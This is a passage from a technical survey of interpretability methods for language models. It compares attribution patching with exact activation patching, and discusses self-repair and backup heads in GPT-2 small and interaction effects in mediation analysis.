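| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than random numbers. But RelP was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which is discouraging because researchers most need an estimate for large models.

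A correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size. Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on the five units with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. The error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. The ranking of heads can still be mostly right despite such errors. On factual questions in Gemma-2 2B, the error was 52%, but the rank correlation with exact patching (Kendall's τ) was 0.72, so about 86% of pairs of heads were in the right order. The lowest rank correlation was 0.35, in Pythia-410M, so about 68% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

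Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily make attribution scores more accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that each unit's error tends to have the same sign across prompts, so averaging doesn't remove it. The errors are also concentrated in a few units, which makes them easier to correct. In one test on GPT-2, four units accounted for 80% of the total error. The team measured exact effects on a few prompts, calculated each head's typical error, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. On factual questions, this cut the error in the estimates of the heads' average effects by 75–79%.

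On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores always had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, higher than that of plain attribution patching. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections was further from the exact ranking. Its ranking was closer only for about the top 50 connections, which was enough to make its circuits at least as faithful as plain attribution patching's on every task. On subject–verb agreement, for example, plain attribution patching underrated the connection from the token vectors to the first MLP block, without which the circuit fails, and it found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections.

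### When the estimate beats the exact measurement

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark for methods of finding circuits. Each method scores the connections in a model, and the benchmark uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes. It then measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, averaged over the sizes, so 0 is perfect. These are the results for the Mary task:

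| How connections were scored | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the tasks. But in Qwen-2.5, both estimates beat the exact measurements they are supposed to approximate. The same thing happened in a small model that the team trained to use a known circuit. There, a connection in the true circuit scored higher than one outside it 73% of the time under attribution patching but only 28% of the time under exact patching, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

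Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection on its own, which may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. The small network shows how the second reason could work. Suppose we can keep only one unit. If we rank the units by exact removal, we keep C, which leaves an output of 0.3 of the original 1.3. Gradient times activation gets the effect of removing A wrong, but if we rank by it, we keep A, which is the better choice because it leaves 1.0.

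A good result on this benchmark therefore shows that the top-scoring connections work well as a set, not that the score agrees with ablation. Working well as a set is closer to what a circuit is supposed to do. Still, some kind of causal signal seems necessary. A method that instead scores connections by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input did much worse than EAP-IG on every task, and worse than random scores on the Mary task in Llama-3.1.

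### Two methods, one task, different circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models and found that they often pick out different units, though they should largely agree if both track exact patching. The average rank correlation between their scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same prompt was 0.36.

The study then compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

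| Circuits compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP, heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 |
| Same task, EAP-IG and RelP, neurons | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 |

A circuit for addition found with EAP-IG typically has more in common with an EAP-IG circuit for another task than with a RelP circuit for addition. This is partly because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models. It also selects more units from early layers.

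This doesn't strictly contradict the high correlations with exact patching. If two scores each have a correlation of r with a third, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1, which is 0.28 when r is 0.8. Ordinary correlations also depend heavily on a few large effects, while a rank correlation gives equal weight to the many small ones. But the overlap figures are for the top-scoring units, where the methods ought to agree. At least one method must be selecting many units that the other leaves out, and comparing the two can't show which is right. A researcher who reports a circuit from one method should at least use exact patching to check the circuit's members and a sample of the units that the other method would have included.

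### Is a selective unit an important one?

Before attribution patching, many researchers judged units by what they respond to. A unit is *class-selective* if it responds much more strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of dogs, than to others. The usual index is

(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ₂ is its average on all the rest. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class.

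Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. This suggested that the neurons that are easiest to describe may be no more important than the confusing ones. The researchers also found that networks that perform better on new data rely less on individual units.

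The result depends partly on measuring accuracy over all classes at once. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes an image classifier's overall accuracy, but found that it can badly damage accuracy on a few classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing 50 percentage points on five of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

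*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) first identified the four units whose removal most harmed a scene classifier's ability to recognise ski resorts, then looked at what those units detect. All four respond to things you would expect to see at a ski resort. This is good evidence that important units can be selective, but it doesn't show that selective units are generally important. A unit could respond strongly to snow without later layers using its output to recognise ski resorts.

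The relationship also seems to vary within a network. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) reports a strong link between selectivity and importance in early layers, which weakens in deeper layers, but no consistent link in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that some of these conflicts arise from removing one unit at a time, since redundant units can hide each other's effects. It avoids the problem by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks don't need selective units and sometimes do better without them. But like the retraining in Tian's experiments, this method doesn't show whether an ordinary network depends on its selective units.

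In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compared attribution scores directly with activations, from which selectivity is computed. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places) contributed to the output of ResNet-50, an image classifier. They then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and for groups that tend to activate together. They could disable a target class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders, with little effect on other classes.

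One reason is that activations in ResNet-50 are never negative, while contributions can be. A channel that is highly active on pictures of spiders may lower the score for "black widow", much as the negative name mover heads attend to "Mary" and lower its score.

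## Why can removing a component change almost nothing?

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" to the output, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Judged by this result alone, these heads would be among the least important in the model, even though they write the answer.

Removal experiments rely on an idea of causation that David Lewis made precise in 1973. Roughly, E depends on C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal work on neural networks assumes this idea, although it fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

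### Two rocks and a bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have broken the bottle alone, the breakage is *overdetermined*. Removing either throw alone wouldn't have saved the bottle, so the breakage depends on neither, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw *preempts* Billy's. Her rock alone breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without her throw.

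Both cases have counterparts in a network. Suppose two neurons each send 1 to a third neuron, which adds its inputs but can't output more than 1. Removing either sender leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. For preemption, suppose a late head copies a name only if no earlier head has already copied it. The late head is idle when an early head has copied the name, so removing it changes nothing. Removing the early head also changes nothing, because the late head then copies the name.

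Mueller thinks that removing one head at a time would find the early head and miss only the late one. This is true if the late head compensates for only part of the early head's removal. If it compensates fully, removing one head at a time misses both.

Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption and knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When units push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has some effect. Preemption is also easier to uncover, because a researcher can remove the units she has already found and look for new ones that now matter. With overdetermination, removing any single unit changes nothing, so she would have to test combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

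As an easier check, Mueller suggests that researchers not only remove a unit when it is active but also switch it on when it is inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. Similarly, Billy's rock would break a bottle that nobody else had aimed at. This is the stimulation condition from the matched interlevel experiments.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A network trained this way might learn redundant components.

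McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they compared each layer's *direct effect*, its own contribution to the answer's logit, with the effect of ablating it. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should generally be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need.

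In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. They showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say they disproved the dropout explanation, but dropout might still encourage self-repair in GPT-2.

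Much of the compensation came from weaker suppression rather than from another layer taking over. Late MLP blocks normally lowered the score of the model's preferred word, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the word was gone. When the team ablated layer 23 of 32, this weaker suppression made up almost all of the response.

A removal experiment can't tell these two forms of compensation apart. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 to the right answer and one other unit responds to its removal:

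| The other unit is | Its contribution before | Output before | Its contribution after | Output after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spare | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| An opponent | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The head seems to contribute 0.3 in both cases. But removing it leaves most of the answer when the other component is a spare, and none of it when the other component opposes the head.

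Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

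Part of the reason is that a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it enlarges everything else by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. That is a drop of only 0.21, even though no other unit behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

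They also traced some of the self-repair to individual neurons that oppose a head's effect and stop when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons responded to different prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair would ever have a single explanation.

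For true spares, they suggest a mechanism that resembles preemption. An early layer might write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first capable head to read it might copy the name and cancel the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains for a later head to act on. As evidence, they report that the backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers had read. But induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have such spares.

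### Removing the main heads first

A backup that does nothing while the main heads work should start to matter once they are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method. Let S be the set of main heads. For every other head u, they compute

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

An effect here is the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not S is present.

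They tested the method on the Mary task, with the three name movers as S. On their prompts, the logit difference was 2.57, and removing the three heads lowered it by only 0.28. They then ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight known backups ranked. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing.

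| Heads ranked by | Requires removing S? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after S | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | Yes | 0.941 |

The result depends on which heads are in S. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the model. With each of these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

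Despite the AUC of 0.941, a researcher using this ranking would find only four known backups among the top eight heads, and six among the top 20. The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To check this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to make a second list of five weak name-copying heads, three of which were known backups. Ranking by growth gave an AUC of 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time.

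### Why the intact model may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues also proved that no score of a certain kind can reliably distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Their proof is a small example. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let b be the activation of a backup. The network's output is

q + (1 − q) · b

There is also an irrelevant unit with activation n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose that b and n are both 1.

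With the main heads present, q is 1 and the output is 1 whatever b is. Setting either b or n to zero leaves the output unchanged. Both gradients are also zero, since a small change to either unit has no effect. The two units match in activation, gradient and removal effect, so any score computed only from those three quantities gives them the same value.

With the main heads removed, q is 0 and the output equals b. Removing the backup now changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant unit still has no effect on it.

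The proof is correct, but it shows only that such a case is possible, and it covers only those three facts about each unit. Other facts about the intact model can reveal a backup. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the growth score, and requires no removal. Ranking them by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers gives 0.93. To use the attention pattern, though, a researcher must already know what a name mover does. Here a hypothesis about the heads' role identified the backups, which general-purpose importance scores from the intact model had failed to do.

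### Where the lost margin comes back

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Before removal | After removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

When the team removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. But the 133 heads not listed as backups compensated for slightly more of the direct loss than the backups did. Their combined effect was against "Mary" before the removal and in favour of it afterwards.

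### Compensation as released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that, in self-repair, the units that seem to compensate were generally already responding to the main signal in the intact model. On their view, weakening the signal weakens these units' response, and no unit has to detect a failure or switch on.

To test this, they needed to weaken a signal by degrees. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differ in one detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set each core neuron to a chosen value v and described the setting as a *dose*:

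λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the midpoint between them. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it signals the opposite verdict.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 2. Setting the activation to 2 is a dose of 0, setting it to 1 is a dose of −1, and setting it to zero is a dose of −2. Zero ablation therefore pushes the neuron well past its signal for "false" instead of only removing the signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if true and false statements are equally common, but the dose on an individual pair can be far from 0, and in these models it reached a magnitude of about 5. Uncontrolled doses may explain some of the noise that earlier researchers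 found in self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much each later direction r contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how r's contribution changes with the core's signal, and "own" is what r contributes when that signal is absent. A *relay* has a positive slope and passes the signal on. A *counterweight* has a negative slope, so its contribution rises as the signal weakens. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line has own ≈ −1.79 and γ ≈ −1.16. This neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core carries no signal and by 0.63 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 1.16, which looks like compensation even though the neuron lowers the margin in all three cases.

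The team found that contributions changed gradually. If a unit switched on only when the core failed, its contribution should instead stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

### How far the linear law goes

The figure of 68 includes every direction whose slope was reliably non-zero. Such a slope shows that the direction responds to the core, but not that the response is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then using them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new values better, with about one-sixth of the error on the team's measure. So the response is smooth and roughly linear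 between doses of −1 and +1, and it levels off beyond −1.

The team chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other directions. They also studied only one kind of question and one position in the text. They accept that some units might barely respond in the intact model and become active only after a removal.

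Another problem is that a counterweight can support the right answer in the intact model, because counterweights are defined by their negative slope. For example, one direction in Mistral-7B normally adds about 0.22 to the right verdict and, by its fitted line, would add 0.39 if the core's signal were reversed. It meets the definition of a counterweight, but it is better described as a helper that can help more.

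On the Mary task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten heads in later layers that Wang and colleagues or later researchers had linked to the task. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which straightened when the team also controlled 10.7. Four of the six known backups in these layers followed the law, and the other two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

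Gong and colleagues' data support a gradual response. When they turned the name movers down in four equal steps, the loss from also removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, as expected from a linear response but not from a switch. But the same data are evidence against describing the backups as opponents, since the eight heads together added 0.57 to the logit difference before anything was removed.

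The two studies disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. They removed a third name mover, 10.0, but this can't explain the disagreement, because heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 10.6 doesn't receive the output of 10.0. They also used zero ablation, which may have perturbed the model much more, and measured only the head's direct contribution, and either difference could contribute to the disagreement.

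Evidence from other models suggests that both spares and opponents exist. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, even without ablation. It also showed that changing how strongly one layer writes changes how strongly the next one opposes it. This pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups on the Mary task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), ten retrieval heads were removed one by one from Pythia-410M. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while the heads that suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

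### Is a dormant backup a component?

One argument for including dormant backups is that an explanation should predict what would happen if something changed. A circuit without backups wrongly predicts that GPT-2 small will fail when it loses its name movers. Wang and colleagues' completeness test penalises a circuit for such mistakes. On Gong and colleagues' version of the test, adding their eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups cut the gap between the circuit's response and the model's from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal cut it to 0.18, though only one of those was a known backup. A better completeness score is therefore weak evidence that a particular head belongs in the circuit.

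Toyoshima and colleagues' theory allows an idle part to have a function. It also favours counting backup heads as components, since they are disposed to copy names even when another head already does so. Rushing and Nanda add that these heads do copy names in other text when no head has been removed. Copying names may therefore be what they ordinarily do, and "backup" may describe their behaviour on one set of sentences.

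The case against counting a backup head as a component is that it plays no causal role in the answer on a particular sentence. It contributes nothing to the choice of "Mary", whereas a working second kidney does contribute to the body's function. The head is more like Billy's rock, which could have broken the bottle but didn't. If potential contributions count, it is hard to know where to stop, since many units might affect the answer after some intervention. McGrath and colleagues also ask why a network would have a defence against damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of the network.

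The case against counting a head as a component is stronger if the head is completely dormant on the sentences in question. Such a head is a component of the mechanism for choosing "Mary" when the name movers are missing, which is a different behaviour from choosing "Mary" in the intact model. Researchers who care about the behaviour without name movers, for example because they want to disable a capability by removing heads, have to include the dormant head.

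Few of GPT-2 small's backups seem to be completely dormant, though. Together, the eight contribute 0.57 in the intact model, over a fifth of what the three name movers contribute, so they matter a little in ordinary behaviour and much more after the name movers are removed. Head 10.6 contributes only 0.07, which makes it closer to dormant. Head 10.7 is always active and normally lowers the score of the name that the name movers copy, which helps explain why the logit difference is no larger. Calling it a backup would therefore misdescribe its role, even though its response makes up for some of the loss when the name movers are removed.

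## How does a component's importance depend on the rest of the network?

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so removing it normally helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary". In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Sankaran Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed this head from the intact model and from a model without the three name movers. The logit difference rose by 1.25 in the intact model but fell by 0.27 in the other, even though the head's weights were the same in both.

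Backup heads are the best-known example of heads whose effects depend on other heads. But a similar dependence can affect any patching experiment, even one that changes only one unit.

### Four runs of the model

Activation patching needs two inputs. Here the *clean* input is the Mary sentence, and the *corrupted* input is the same template with three new names. Let Y(r, u) be the logit difference when the model runs on input r and the unit's activation comes from input u. Both r and u can be 1 for clean or 0 for corrupted, which gives four possible runs. The layers after the unit recompute as usual.

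Most researchers corrupt the unit in a clean run. The drop in the output is the *natural indirect effect*:

NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

One can also restore the unit's clean activation in a corrupted run. The rise in the output is the *pure indirect effect*:

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Both terms come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. (Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for the restoring experiment, so the names vary between papers.) The gap between the two is the *interaction effect*:

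INT = NIE − PIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

It measures how much more the unit matters when the rest of the network processes the clean input than when it processes the corrupted one. For example, suppose information reaches the output by two paths, one through the unit and one around it, and each path carries 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| The output | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | PIE | NIE | INT |
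|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paths | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs either path | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Adds the paths | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the output needs both the path through a unit and another path, restoring only the unit in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because the other path is still corrupted. If either path is enough, corrupting only the unit does no damage, because the other path still works. Either experiment alone would therefore make the unit look useless in one of these networks and essential in the other. Every unit in a transformer has a path around it, since the residual stream carries the other units' outputs past it to later layers.

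Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the natural indirect effect (NIE) as the pure indirect effect (PIE) plus an interaction (INT) that researchers had overlooked. The arithmetic is right, but one could just as well write PIE = NIE − INT and say that the restoring experiment had left out the interaction. The pure effect is "pure" because only paths through the unit carry clean information, but it still depends on the background, which in this case is the corrupted one.

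These two experiments closely resemble the inhibition and stimulation conditions in Craver's matched experiments. A unit on one of two necessary paths fails the stimulation test, and a unit on one of two redundant paths fails the inhibition test, even though both units lie between the input and the output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, presents the corrupting experiment as a test of necessity and the restoring one as a test of sufficiency. That reading is fair if necessary means necessary while everything else is clean, and sufficient means sufficient while everything else is corrupted.

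*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the same logic into a search method. The paper showed that a search that corrupts connections finds all the inputs to a "both" gate but not all the inputs to an "either" gate, and that a search that restores them does the reverse. Both searches find additive connections. A connection found only by the corrupting search is therefore probably part of a "both" gate, and one found only by the restoring search is probably part of an "either" gate. This sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. A search with a lower threshold will also pick up weak additive connections that the other misses, which will look like parts of gates.

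### When the interaction disappears

Let δ be the change in the unit's output between the two inputs, and let β be the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

INT = δᵀH̄β

where H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the output curves, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the unit responds identically to both inputs, if nothing else changes, or if the later layers simply add the two changes. When the team moved six heads gradually from their clean activations to their corrupted ones, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

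The main error in attribution patching has a similar formula, ½δᵀHδ. Both δs are the change in the unit, so measuring the unit's effect exactly removes this error. The interaction remains because it also depends on β, the change in the rest of the network.

The interaction is mostly absent from models built with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers often use these models to check methods for finding circuits because they know the right answer in advance. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A unit can therefore interact with the rest of the network only if a later operation combines its output with something else that the corruption changed, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found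 no interaction as large as 0.00001 for any unit on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching changed the output. A method could therefore get a perfect score on most of these models without being tested on interactions.

The choice of measure can also create an interaction. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and everything else contributes −0.5. The logit difference is 1.5 with both heads clean, 0.5 with one and −0.5 with neither. Corrupting one head in the clean run and restoring one in the corrupted run both change it by 1, so there is no interaction. But if we record only whether the model prefers the right name, restoring one head turns a wrong answer into a right one, while corrupting one leaves the answer right, so either head appears to be enough.

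Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that for networks whose parts add their contributions, there are pairs of inputs for which patching any single part flips the decision while ablating any single part does not. No part of the network is compensating for anything, although the result resembles self-repair. The two methods disagree because patching measures how much a part's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its whole contribution on one of them. If a part contributes 3 on one input and 2.9 on the other, patching it changes the output by 0.1 and ablating it changes the output by about 3.

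Khemais also measured an interaction of this general kind in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the additive theory tended to predict the damaged network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 ablations, the theory seemed to work whenever the interaction was below a clear threshold, but the threshold didn't hold in the other 25.

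### Two directions, two rankings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both effects and compared the rankings. In one of their tasks, greater-than, the model should complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

| Task | Model | Corrupted input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
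| Mary task | GPT-2 small | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Mary task | GPT-2 small | Three new names | 0.509 |
| Mary task | GPT-2 medium | Three new names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

A gender-bias task came in between, at 0.603. The two Mary results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison, because only the corrupted sentence differs between them. The correlations for the larger models may make the practical problem look worse than it is, since most heads in a large model probably have tiny effects whose order hardly matters.

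The heads in the Mary circuit do have large effects, though, and many of them change places. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three new names in the corrupted one and ranks out of 144 in brackets:

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4th) | 0.113 (20th) | −0.368 |
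| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 (7th) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | −1.249 (144th) | 0.365 |

Wang and colleagues never ran a direct stimulation test on the name movers, but the figure of 2.575 is the result of such a test for one of them, head 9.9. The head's output alone shifts the model strongly towards "Mary". But when head 9.9 is corrupted in the clean run, the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case, because it is the second most helpful head by one measure and the third most harmful by the other.

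The induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. Corrupting it in the clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head except 8.6, but restoring it in the corrupted run achieves almost nothing. The head signals where the repeated name first appeared, which can steer the name movers towards or away from names in the sentence. Restoring this signal probably doesn't help because the corrupted sentence contains other people's names, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

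Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the published circuit, which has 26 heads. The top 26 heads by natural effect leave out some of the heads that copy names, because the four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 15th and 128th. Those four rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect, but the top 26 by that measure leave out nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. Of the circuit's nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by pure effect, while all nine are in the top 26 by natural effect.

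Similar prompts reduce the interaction, but they can do so by hiding components from both experiments. For example, the two rankings agree on prompts that swap the names, but with those prompts all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by natural effect as well. This is probably because swapping the names leaves the position of the repeated name unchanged, and these heads mostly pass on position.

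### Removing several heads at once

Interactions also occur between particular heads. If we remove heads A and B together, the total effect is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + X(A, B)

where the *cross-interaction* X(A, B) is the amount by which removing either head changes the effect of removing the other. For the two kidneys, each single effect is about zero and X is everything. For larger sets, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that there is one such term for every group of two or more heads, so a list of single-head effects can't in general predict what a whole circuit does.

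Gong and colleagues measured a large cross-interaction between the name movers and their backups. Removing the name movers together had an effect of 0.28, close to the 0.30 predicted by adding their separate effects. Removing the eight backups together had an effect of 0.30, slightly less than the predicted 0.37. But removing all eleven heads had an effect of 1.30, almost twice the predicted 0.67.

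MLP blocks interact too. In the greater-than task, the second and third blocks of GPT-2 small seem to overlap in function. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed them separately, the damage was 0.374 and 0.517, which add up to 0.891. Removing both did more damage, 1.107, which could not have been predicted from the separate scores. Researchers had described the early blocks as mostly a chain, in which each block relies on earlier ones, but in a chain, removing a second block should add little damage.

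The oddest result concerns the whole Mary circuit. The team replaced heads' activations with their activations on the three-name sentences:

| Heads replaced | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing only the circuit, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If the intact model started near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, replacing all the heads left it with almost no preference between the names, as expected. Replacing only the circuit left it preferring "John".

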